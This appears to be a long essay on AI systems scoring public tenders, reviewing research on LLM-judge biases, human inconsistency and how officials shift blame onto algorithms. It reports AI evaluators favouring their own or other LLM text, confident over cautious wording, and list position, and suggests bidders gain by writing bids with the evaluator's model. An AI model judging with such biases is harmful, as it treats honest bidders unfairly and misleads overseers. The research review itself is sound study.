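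No one who awards a contract on more than one ground can be neutral between values. Suppose a city is buying school meals. Firm A would charge €200,000 a year less than firm B, but B would employ 30 people who have been out of work for years. If the city chooses A, it values each of those jobs at less than about €6,700 a year, and if it chooses B, at more. A city that buys on price alone values them at zero. An AI can apply whatever value the council sets on a job, but it cannot find a neutral one. If the operator only tells it to pick the best offer, it will still trade jobs against money, at a rate that comes from its training and that no voter has seen.

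### Preference for text written by AI

One of the best-studied ways that LLMs fail to treat like cases alike is by preferring text that an LLM wrote. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested five LLMs on pairs of descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by an LLM. The items were 109 products from an online shop, 100 research papers and 250 films. The models had to recommend one of the two and saw each pair in both orders. A small group of people also chose between the descriptions, without knowing who had written them. The table shows how often the LLMs and the people chose the item with GPT-4's description.

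| Item | LLMs | People |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Research papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The older GPT-3.5 wrote less appealing descriptions. LLMs chose the products it described 66% of the time, while people chose them 29% of the time. For films, there was almost no gap between LLMs and people.

Perhaps LLMs write better descriptions than people do. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) told critics that they count as bias only the amount by which an LLM's preference exceeds that of people. Their result therefore depends heavily on the human comparison, which used just 13 research assistants, six for each type of item. Such a small sample is unlikely to explain the 53-point gap between LLMs and people on products, but it could easily explain much of the 12-point gap on films.

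A bidder would also want to know whether a model prefers its own writing to that of other models. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the same data and found no sign of this. Across the three types of item, models chose their own text over the human version only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from the text's general appeal and the chooser's habits. The 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 4.6 points, so there may still be a small effect. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. Żatuchin declares a competing interest, as he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the calculation uses public data. It covers only models from 2024 or earlier.

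Newer models did prefer their own answers in a medical test. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one. To separate favouritism from quality, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The effect was about half as large in simulated conversations with patients.

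Other tests found no such bias. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), LLMs that checked whether AI reviewers had spotted planted errors did not favour reviewers from their own developer. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that LLMs did not prefer answers from their own model family, after accounting for how human raters and the other LLMs judged the answers.

Part of the disagreement may come from what the models were judging. Żatuchin notes that in some experiments a model's own text also states the answer the model would give anyway. This could explain the medical result, because a model that recommends a certain drug will probably also treat that drug as the right answer when it ranks the options. In Laurito's test, both descriptions concerned the same item, so there was little to agree or disagree about. If so, a builder who uses the same model as the evaluator gains most by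 letting it choose the construction method as well as the wording.

Hiring is the closest parallel to a tender. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several LLMs rewrite 2,245 résumés written before generative AI became common. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same LLM as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who had written their own. The results were more mixed when a model compared its own version with another model's. DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred its own, but GPT-4o had no consistent preference.

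The lesson for a firm bidding in Albania would be to let a capable LLM write its bid. Firms that write their own would lose out, perhaps including a small builder with good references and plain prose. If price and quality each count for half the score and two bids are otherwise equal, four extra quality points for style let a firm charge about 4% more than the lowest bidder and still tie. On a €10 million contract, that is over €400,000.

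Firms may also choose OpenAI's models because Diella runs on them. If they all do, no firm gains an advantage, but the bids may become so alike that the quality score barely distinguishes them. Under Rama's plan Diella would also oversee the specifications, so a single model could shape the requirements, the bids and the evaluation. It would be likely to miss its own mistakes at every stage, like the AI manager in Project Vend.

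Xu and colleagues cut an LLM evaluator's preference for its own text over human writing by more than half, either by telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from or by combining its vote with those of smaller models. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of models from different developers. None of these methods would remove a preference that all LLMs share.

### Order, length and confident wording

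Older LLMs often chose an option because of its place in the list. In the experiments by Laurito and colleagues, GPT-4 picked the first film 73% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models released up to April 2026 and found very large differences between them. Each model saw every pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased model would pick the first and second answers equally often. Claude Opus 4.6 deviated from an even split by 0.4 percentage points, GPT-5.4 by 8.3 and the small model Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Later models have improved further. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports that five LLMs from 2026 hardly changed their verdicts when two answers swapped places.

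Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Their low cost, about a thirty-seventh of that of the 2026 LLMs, could tempt a government with thousands of bids to score. All eight changed verdicts when the order of the answers changed. When someone rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%.

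The length of a text affects AI judgments less than it used to, though results vary by test. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the verdict in any of the 21 models they tested. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with longer versions of them and found that Llama favoured the longer text, Claude slightly favoured the shorter, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. An authority could reduce any such bias by setting a page limit, as many already do for the sake of human readers.

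Confident language is harder to control. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) rewrote 504 research papers, changing the style but not the content. One pair of versions differed in how confident it sounded (for example, "poses a clear challenge" and "appears challenging"), and another imitated native and non-native English. Six LLMs then reviewed each version separately.

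Native-sounding English made almost no difference, which is good news for foreign bidders and immigrants, but confident writing had a clear advantage over cautious writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the cautious version higher for 6%, with the rest tied. It would have accepted only the confident version for 21% of papers and only the cautious one for 2.8%. GPT-5.5 favored confidence less, at 20% to 8%.

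The cautious versions were unusually hesitant, with about 14 hedging expressions per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals. The confident versions scored significantly higher than the originals with only two of the six models. So the experiment mostly shows that hesitant writing lowers scores. That could still do harm in procurement, where an honest engineer writes that ground conditions may delay a tunnel and a reckless competitor promises to finish it in 18 months. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that writing style affects human reviewers too. All the papers they tested were in English, so the results do not show how an LLM would compare bids written in Albanian.

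### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A Dutch tax authority's risk model treated people unequally for years, and the stakes were higher than with research papers or résumés. The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs in advance and can claim the money back if they don't qualify. From 2013, the model gave applications a risk score and sent those with the highest scores to an official for checking.

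Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score, as did having a low income. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a self-learning system in which a high score marked a family as suspicious but gave the official no reason why.

Officials could then demand that families under suspicion repay the whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or pursued them under this exceptionally harsh rule. Many had low incomes or a migration background. Some lost their homes or jobs, and debts broke up families.

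The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later imposed a €2.75 million fine. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The cabinet resigned the following month.

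The model was far simpler than an LLM and did not decide who had to repay. Parliament had passed the strict law, officials applied it, and judges upheld their decisions for years. Officials also used nationality in their own fraud investigations, so a purely human process would not have been free of prejudice. But although the model had no personal stake in any family's benefits, it made some parents more likely to face a ruinous law because of their nationality. In a tender, a variable such as a firm's age or country of registration could have the same effect. Deleting the variable may not help if the system can infer it from others, such as an owner's surname or address.

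### How much human officials vary

Human officials are inconsistent, which sets a low standard for an AI to meet. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the word "noise" for unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. Executives at one insurance company expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. The book also cites American asylum cases that were assigned to judges at random, where one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. It is similarly unfair to a bidder if its quality score depends on who sits on the committee.

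*Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) is the best-known evidence that tiredness affects officials. It analysed 1,112 parole rulings by eight Israeli judges, who took two meal breaks a day. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. Many people have cited the study as proof that hungry judges are harsh.

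The order of the cases was not random, however. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions*, found that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer, who win less often at any hour, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had a lawyer. Glöckner (2016), in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited*, then showed by simulation that sensible planning could produce much of the drop. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will fill the last minutes with quick refusals. Fatigue may still play some part, but the parole study can't show how much. The asylum figures are stronger evidence against human officials because those cases were assigned to judges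 at random.

### How much language models vary

An LLM does not get hungry, and it is in the same state for its thousandth bid of the day as for its first. Its answers vary for other reasons. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had six models each review the same ten papers ten times. On a scale from 1 to 10, the scores for a single paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5 for four of the models, 0.85 for GLM4.7 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Two reviews of the same paper would typically differ by about half a point with the four steadier models and by 1.4 points with Gemini. This variation is smaller than the underwriters'.

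Operators can reduce the variation by turning off most of the randomness in how the model picks words. Even then, Norman and colleagues found that verdicts were less stable on hard questions. Average reliability between repeated runs fell from 0.943 to 0.911, where 1 means perfect agreement. Rephrasing the instructions seems to matter less than expected. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues tried different versions of their reviewing instructions, all the effects of style kept their direction and significance.

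An AI evaluator may keep finding faults to the end of a long document but miss the most important ones. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Ghosh, Saim and Jiang, 2026) compared where human and AI reviewers of research papers find faults. People related 8.4% of their criticisms to the appendix, while four recent models related 62% of theirs to it. The gap was smaller for criticisms that drew on the appendix alone, at 4% for people and 14% for the models. People made fewer criticisms as the appendix went on, but the models did not. This persistence would be useful in procurement, where the clause that lets a supplier raise its prices may well be in an annex. However, the models concentrated on small statistical details and seldom questioned a paper's central idea. An AI evaluating bids for ambulances might similarly penalise a flaw in a maintenance table and overlook that the vehicle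 is too wide for the hospital gate.

A model may also never receive part of a long document. Ghosh and colleagues describe how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, limits how much of each command's output it passes to the model. If the output is too long, Codex keeps the beginning and end and cuts the middle, and the model has to request the rest. A tired official who skips forty pages knows they skipped them, but a losing bidder could find out about a cut like this only from the system's logs.

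The habit of searching the appendix was also stronger in newer versions. Fewer than 30% of GPT-5's criticisms concerned the appendix, compared with about 60% to 70% for its successors, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Nobody had announced this change, and the newer models are better by most other measures. Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes alter the models they host without changing the version number. Two identical bids could therefore get different scores in March and October even if the operator changed nothing.

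### Why consistency can repeat an error

Consistency is only half of accuracy. Statisticians divide the average squared error of a set of judgements into two parts:

Mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation around that average. In a hypothetical tender, a cautiously worded bid deserves 80 quality points. A single human official has no bias against it but a noise of 8 points, so the official's mean squared error is 8² = 64. An LLM takes off 5 points on average for the cautious wording and has a noise of 1 point, so its mean squared error is 5² + 1² = 26, which makes it more accurate than the single official.

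A committee can score the bid more accurately than the LLM. If four people score it independently and the authority takes the average, the noise halves to 4 points and the error falls to 16. Averaging four LLM runs reduces the error only to 25.25, because every run repeats the same 5-point mistake. Real committees gain less than this, since members influence one another and may share prejudices.

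Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts every time, with a reliability of 0.992, but had the strongest preference of all 21 models for options in one position. A government that tested it only by running it twice would have missed this bias and judged the model excellent.

A repeated error also affects the same people each time. A firm that loses unfairly before one official may win before the next, but if a single system scores every tender in the country and deducts five points for cautious wording, a firm that writes cautiously loses five points every time. The Dutch parents faced the same problem, since the same model could select them again the following year. But once someone finds a systematic error, the operator can fix it for all later cases at once and work out who deserves redress.

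### Where AI does better than people

In measured comparisons, AI has already beaten human judgement on some tasks. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on bail cases from New York City and compared its choices with the judges' decisions. Their simulation suggested that the algorithm could cut pretrial crime by up to a quarter without jailing more people, or jail about 40% fewer people with no increase in crime. It could do so while lowering the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. Bail suits an algorithm because the outcome to predict is fairly clear, which is whether the defendant appears in court and commits no new crimes.

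LLMs have also done well at reviewing. In a test by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with human reviewers on the original research papers slightly more than the reviewers agreed with one another (0.882 to 0.835). It also had the strongest preference for confident wording of the six models, so close agreement with people does not rule out a serious bias. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reports from other studies that GPT-4 marked 300 university placement essays very consistently and agreed moderately well with human markers, but that automated markers tend to favour text written by GPT models.

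None of these experiments involved officials awarding public contracts. The case for AI is strongest for questions in a tender that have a right answer, such as whether a certificate is valid, whether the sums add up or whether a bid contradicts its own annex. To compare an LLM with human committees on quality scores, a government could give the same old bids to its LLM and to several separate committees. It would need to shuffle the order, rewrite some bids in plainer language and see whose scores change more. If the contracts have since ended, it could also check which scores best predicted the quality of the finished work.

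## How blame can be moved from officials to a machine

An evaluator more accurate than any human committee would still sometimes choose a supplier that fails, and somebody would have to explain the choice. Albania's opposition Democratic Party argued that the government would use Diella to evade responsibility for procurement violations, according to Kosovo 2.0's *Diella* (2025).

Officials can use software as a shield from blame without having planned to. A minister may install procurement software in good faith and realize only during the first scandal that he or she can blame the software. The software becomes a shield when a person made the choices that decided the outcome but avoids being questioned about them.

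### Related ideas

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap in a 2004 paper. If a machine keeps learning after its maker has sold it, neither the maker nor the user can fully predict what it will do, so it seems unfair to blame either of them for the harm it causes. One of his examples is a lift that learns from passenger traffic and one day leaves somebody waiting on a high floor. An official who set the weight on quality so that a friend's firm would win does deserve blame, but would find it convenient to use the machine as a shield by claiming that there is a true gap, in which nobody is to blame.

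In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, give the example of a personnel officer who ranks job applicants with unsuitable software. She is poorly trained, her managers encourage everyone to use the software, and she has little time to assess the candidates herself. If the ranking is unfair, part of the blame belongs to the managers, but a rejected applicant may be entitled to an explanation only from the personnel department. Responsibility can be obscured in this way without any machine, but an AI office-holder makes it easier for the people involved to avoid blame, because they can all attribute the decision to it.

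The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed using the computer as a scapegoat among the barriers to accountability in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). A bank clerk who tells a customer that the computer made the mistake may be right about the cause, but leaves out whoever wrote, bought or misused the program. This is the closest parallel to using an AI minister to shield officials from blame. The main difference is that the clerk makes up the excuse afterwards, whereas an AI minister has a title and public duties before anything goes wrong.

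The economist Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) for a system that absorbs complaints before they reach anyone who could act on them. An airline passenger who loses a seat can complain to gate staff, but the staff only apply a policy, and the people who wrote it never hear the complaint. A sink can harm an organisation's leaders, because they don't learn what is going wrong. A system that shields leaders from blame usually includes a sink, but it works to their advantage.

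Blame can also move from the machine to a person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but they charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. In an AI ministry, the official who signs off the system's recommendations could end up in the same position. Whether blame falls on the machine or on this official, the people who chose and configured the system may escape it.

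### Why officials want protection from blame

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials adopt strict numerical rules when outsiders distrust them and can overturn their decisions. He calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". The US Army Corps of Engineers made its cost-benefit analysis increasingly rigid as rival agencies and other opponents attacked its projects. French state engineers, who belonged to a secure elite, could rely more on their own judgement.

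His account fits Albania well, since a government accused of rigging tenders has much to gain from decisions that seem to come from nobody. It also complicates the charge that such governments automate decisions to deflect blame, because public distrust makes officials want protection from blame and also makes citizens demand impersonal rules. A minister who automates tenders may be responding to both.

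The political scientist Christopher Hood sorts ways of avoiding blame into three types in *The Blame Game* (2011). Presentational strategies try to change how people see the harm, through excuses, spin or a change of subject. Agency strategies move formal responsibility to someone else, for example by delegating a task or contracting it out. In policy strategies, officials choose procedures that expose them to less blame, such as following a fixed formula instead of using discretion. An AI minister can serve all three. The avatar attracts attention, the title makes it look as if responsibility has moved, and the scoring formula replaces a choice that somebody would have to defend.

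Officials and managers used such strategies long before computers. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, quote a consultancy that advertised temporary executives who would make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leaders would start "untainted by any residual negative feelings". An AI minister could stay in office, because its operator could release a new version and blame the old one.

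### How the shield works, step by step

Suppose a government gives an AI minister the job of buying school meals. The winning firm turns out to have no proper kitchens, and children fall ill.

Officials can shift blame to a machine only if the government presents the authority as the machine's and the public believes that the machine decides. Rama's plan of November 2026 makes this harder because it leaves the decisions to humans.

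The choice of configuration then has to drop from view. In this example, a minister had removed the rule that bidders must have experience of running kitchens. A measure of responsibility that Bartling and Fischbacher propose shows why it matters whether people know this. Each person's share of responsibility is the rise in the probability of harm that their choice caused, divided by the total rise:

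Responsibility = rise in probability from one person's choice / total rise in probability

Suppose the chance of picking a bad supplier was 10% under the old rules and rose to 60% when the minister removed the experience rule. The AI then picked a bad supplier, which raised the chance to 100%. The minister caused 50 of the 90 percentage points of increase, so the minister's share of responsibility is 56%. If nobody knows that the minister changed the rule, the whole increase seems to come from the AI, and the minister's apparent share is zero. Bartling and Fischbacher also assume that chance cannot be responsible for anything, so if people treat the AI like a die and know about the rule change, they will hold the minister fully responsible.

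In December 2020, leaders at Stanford's medical centre tried to hide how their system for allocating Covid vaccines was configured, after the first distribution included only seven of more than 1,300 resident doctors. They apologised and blamed "very complex algorithms", according to Joo, in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*. The algorithm was a fairly short points formula that people had written. Journalists published it, revealing that it gave points for age and for work in a particular unit, which disadvantaged young doctors who rotate between departments.

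Officials can move blame to a machine only if the harm looks like the machine's doing. This works less well if a newspaper reports that the minister went on holiday with the firm's owner, because people then have a human explanation. If the firm merely overcharges, people may not notice, and then there is no blame to move.

Questions must then go to something that cannot answer them. Kosovo 2.0 points out that parliament can question or dismiss a human minister and prosecutors can charge one, but Diella does not explain its decisions and bears no political or legal responsibility. Tech Policy Press describes a "responsibility vacuum" in which officials say they only used a tool and companies say they only provided a service. This step works only if no rule gives a named person the duty to answer. Albania has such a rule, a decree that makes Rama responsible for Diella, so officials there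 could deflect blame this way only if parliament and the courts failed to use it.

Anger at a machine also has no useful target. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports that after Herzberg's death, people in Arizona attacked self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with the accident.

Finally, the operator promises a technical fix, and the public has to accept it in place of an explanation. A fix is often necessary. In the school-meals case, restoring the experience rule would protect children, but it would not reveal who removed it or why. The operator might instead offer a second AI to check the first. That may not satisfy citizens. *When artificial intelligence meets accountability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that citizens consider humans more legitimate than AI systems in holding others to account.

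### The 2020 exam grades in England

The British government cancelled school exams in England in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to ensure as far as possible that grades followed a similar distribution to earlier years. Teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. For larger groups, Ofqual's statistical model used the rankings but not the estimated grades, and assigned grades largely according to the school's past results. An outstanding pupil at a school that seldom got top grades was therefore likely to be marked down. Pupils in small classes kept their teachers' grades, which helped private schools, where such classes are more common.

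When the A-level results came out on 13 August, almost 40% of grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, called the results "robust". Pupils protested, and four days later the government and Ofqual switched to the teachers' grades. On 26 August Johnson told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades.

The model did roughly what Williamson had asked for, which was to keep the national distribution of grades stable, although the word "mutant" suggests that it had changed into something its makers had not intended. It could keep the distribution stable only by overruling many teachers, because their estimates were on average well above earlier results. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, later told a parliamentary committee that the fundamental mistake was believing that the public would ever accept this way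 of awarding grades.

Blaming the algorithm protected ministers better than officials. Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, resigned the day before Johnson's remark. The next day, the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the most senior civil servant in the education department, would leave because the prime minister wanted new leadership there. Williamson stayed in his post for another year. Collier and Slater lost their jobs over a policy whose main aim a minister had set, though they had far more power than Elish's safety driver and so were not crumple zones in the usual sense.

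### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme, begun in 2015, that claimed money back from people who had received welfare. It compared the income they had reported to the benefits agency with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not supply further evidence, the system divided the annual income equally among the 26 fortnights of the year.

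This method produces false debts for people whose income varies. A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly claim benefits for the other half while earning nothing. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would apply that average to every fortnight, including those in which she claimed benefits, and calculate that she had been overpaid.

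The government at first blamed the recipients, treating the mismatch as a sign that they had misreported their income. They had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before. They struggled to reach anyone who could help, because the early letters left out the phone number of the team that handled the cases. When the scandal broke, the scheme's nickname drew attention to a robot, though the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. Officials and ministers had made the important decisions to use averages, remove most human checks and make recipients disprove the debts. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method did not comply with the law.

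In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averages was unlawful. It had claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 430,000 people this way, and later agreed to repay the money and settle a class action. In July 2023 a Royal Commission, an inquiry with the power to compel witnesses and documents, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The former judge who led it, Catherine Holmes, found that Scott Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled. Morrison was social services minister when the scheme was designed and later became prime minister. He rejected the finding.

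In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times, and named two former heads of department. Those still employed received penalties such as fines and demotions. The national anti-corruption body first declined to investigate the people the Royal Commission had referred to it, then reversed this decision in 2025.

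The attempt to shift blame to the machine failed in the end because the inquiry could see the configuration and question the people who had chosen it. But the Royal Commission reported eight years after the scheme began, and Morrison's party had lost power by then. Even when shifting blame eventually fails, a delay this long protects politicians while they hold office.

### The Minab school strike

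In the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. American forces used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled system, to help strike targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the cause is disputed and that US officials have cited old intelligence, disregarded warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir sees no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know whether Claude had played any part in the strike and said a human makes the final decision.

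Some of these explanations would protect the people who offer them. Blaming AI could protect any officers who ignored a warning, while stressing the human decision could protect the companies. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so it was still unclear who would be held responsible for the strike.

### Experiments on delegating to people and machines

Cases show that politicians try to move blame, but not how much blame they would otherwise have received. Experiments can measure this by changing who made the decision and keeping the harm the same.

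Bartling and Fischbacher tested delegation between people. The main version of their experiment involved 144 students in Zurich. In each group of four, player A could split 20 points fairly (5 each), split them unfairly (9 each for A and B, 1 each for the other two), or let B choose between the two splits. One of the other two players could then give up one point to take away up to seven points from the rest of the group.

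Players who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When they delegated and B chose it, they lost 1.31, or 69% less, and B lost 3.96. Players seem to have expected this, since 56% of them delegated when punishment was possible and 17% did when it was not.

In another version, with 132 students, A could delegate to a computerised die that had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. Delegating to the die cut A's punishment from 4.64 points to 2.98, or by 36%, even though the die had no intentions and A knew the odds. This reduction was about half as large as when A delegated to a person. Delegating to an AI official could have an effect between the two, since the AI appears to choose for reasons but has nothing to lose.

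Feier and colleagues replaced the die with an algorithm that could make mistakes. They had 149 students in Germany solve visual puzzles, then choose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's pay. For some, the agent was another student, and for the rest it was an algorithm with the same error rate as the students. The person affected could add or deduct up to €4.

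When the answer was wrong, people in the algorithm group gave an average of €1.30 to a student who had delegated to the algorithm and €0.85 to one who had answered without delegating, a significant difference (p = 0.041). In the human group, the averages were €0.83 and €0.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to a machine makes it easier to avoid punishment than delegating to a person, but they did not test the two differences against each other. Calculated from their p-values, the gap between the differences is about €0.35, with a standard error of about €0.27, so it could be due to chance.

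The lack of an effect for human agents seems to contradict the Zurich results. The results probably differ because it is easier to move blame to someone who acted badly than to someone who made a mistake. In Zurich, the person who received the decision knowingly chose to take money from others, whereas in Germany the agent only got a puzzle wrong.

### Experiments on officials who use AI

Several experiments suggest that AI can protect officials from blame. Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness information*, asked 1,098 Chinese citizens about administrative errors. Participants blamed the authorities less when AI had made the decision or assisted with it. *The algorithm let them do it*, which used scenarios from courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare, found that people held a biased decision-maker less responsible when AI had advised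 the decision, though human advice had about the same effect. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, found that people were less outraged by discrimination when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person.

Experiments about American judges found no such protection. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian in another crash. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others an algorithm, a probation officer or both gave advice. The 2,765 participants blamed the judge more when the judge had followed the algorithm than when the judge had decided alone, by 9% of the scale. When the judge had rejected the algorithm's advice, the increase was about 6% of the scale. These effects were small, between 0.16 and 0.28 standard deviations across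 all the versions with advice, and a follow-up with 1,423 people found no significant difference. Participants also blamed the algorithm, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result. Many thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgement, including one who wrote of judges that "they hold the office".

For *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (2025), Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Respondents held public bodies no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a human, but they assigned more responsibility when the body had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside company had. If Diella failed, the Albanian government would therefore have a reason to stress the role of OpenAI, whose models Diella runs on.

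AI can even increase the blame on a human colleague. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 302, 602, 296 and 601 people. Each study described a two-member bank team that had done something wrong, such as discriminating against loan applicants, but did not make clear which member was at fault. Participants held a human employee more responsible when the other member was an AI rather than a human. The difference was 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, or 0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations, and it appeared even when participants imagined themselves as the employee. The second study traced it to the belief that an AI has less autonomy than a person. The studies were not preregistered, but all four had similar results.

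### Why the results conflict

The experiments put the human and the machine in different positions, as the table shows.

| Who might be blamed | What the machine does | Compared with | Effect on their blame or punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player in a money game | A die decides | Making the unfair choice oneself | 36% less |
| Student with a puzzle | An algorithm does the task | One's own mistake | €0.44 more in reward |
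| Chinese authorities | AI decides or assists | A human official's error | Less |
| Dutch public body | An algorithm discriminates | A human discriminates | No reduction |
| American judge | An algorithm advises | The judge deciding alone | Slightly more, or no clear change |
| Bank employee | An AI is a teammate | A human teammate | 7 to 14 points more out of 100 |

Using a machine seems most likely to protect people from blame when it takes over the whole task, and least likely when a person still has to use judgment. The judge and the bank employee were supposed to think for themselves, so relying on a machine could look like a second failure. This suggests that an AI minister that decides alone would protect a prime minister more than one whose recommendations an official must approve. If an official approves them, the blame may move to that official.

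The bank studies measured how much responsibility people assign to one member of a team for a shared failure. People hold an employee more responsible when the other member is an AI, which they see as a constrained tool, than when it is a second human, who can be held responsible for half. This does not mean that the employee would have received less blame for deciding alone, which is the comparison the judge experiments tested.

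Participants' answers also depend on how researchers ask them to assign blame. If the shares must add up to 100%, blaming the AI leaves less blame for everyone else. Joo tested the effect of making an AI seem more human, using both this method and separate ratings for each party. When 101 people divided the blame into shares, those who read about "Tony", a fun-loving AI that played the guitar, assigned more to the AI and less to the company than those who read about an unnamed one. The effects were about 0.35 standard deviations and were significant only in a one-sided test. When 163 people rated each party separately, a human-like description again increased blame for the AI but did not significantly reduce it for anyone else. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) examines the same problem by comparing how mock jurors divide fault before and after the AI is removed as an option.

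A change in stated blame also does not always change punishment. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025), people considered selfish decision-makers more responsible if they had followed AI advice than if they had followed human advice, but punished them equally. A minister cares mostly about punishment, such as losing office. The judge experiments found no effect on whether people would vote for the judge.

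These differences in method do not fully explain why Chinese and Dutch participants disagreed, since both groups judged public authorities and compared AI with humans. One study concerned administrative errors and the other discrimination, which people may find harder to excuse. The Dutch participants had also lived through the childcare benefits scandal and may have learned from it to look for the people behind an algorithm.

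None of the experiments gave an AI a government title. Feier and colleagues deliberately gave their algorithm no name, voice or face, and suggest that a more human-like one might have strong effects. Diella has all three features. Joo's results suggest that they would lead people to blame Diella more, but not necessarily to blame Rama less. In the two studies in which Joo asked how much people blamed the government, seeing the AI as more human made no significant difference to their answers.

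### Whether officials expect protection

Officials may act on the belief that AI will shield them from blame, even if the public would still blame them. Alex Albright's research on bail in Kentucky found that an algorithm's lenient recommendation made judges about 50% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expect to be blamed less for a mistake if they followed the recommendation. Judges could also have followed it because they trusted its accuracy, so the figure does not show how much of the change came from fear of blame.

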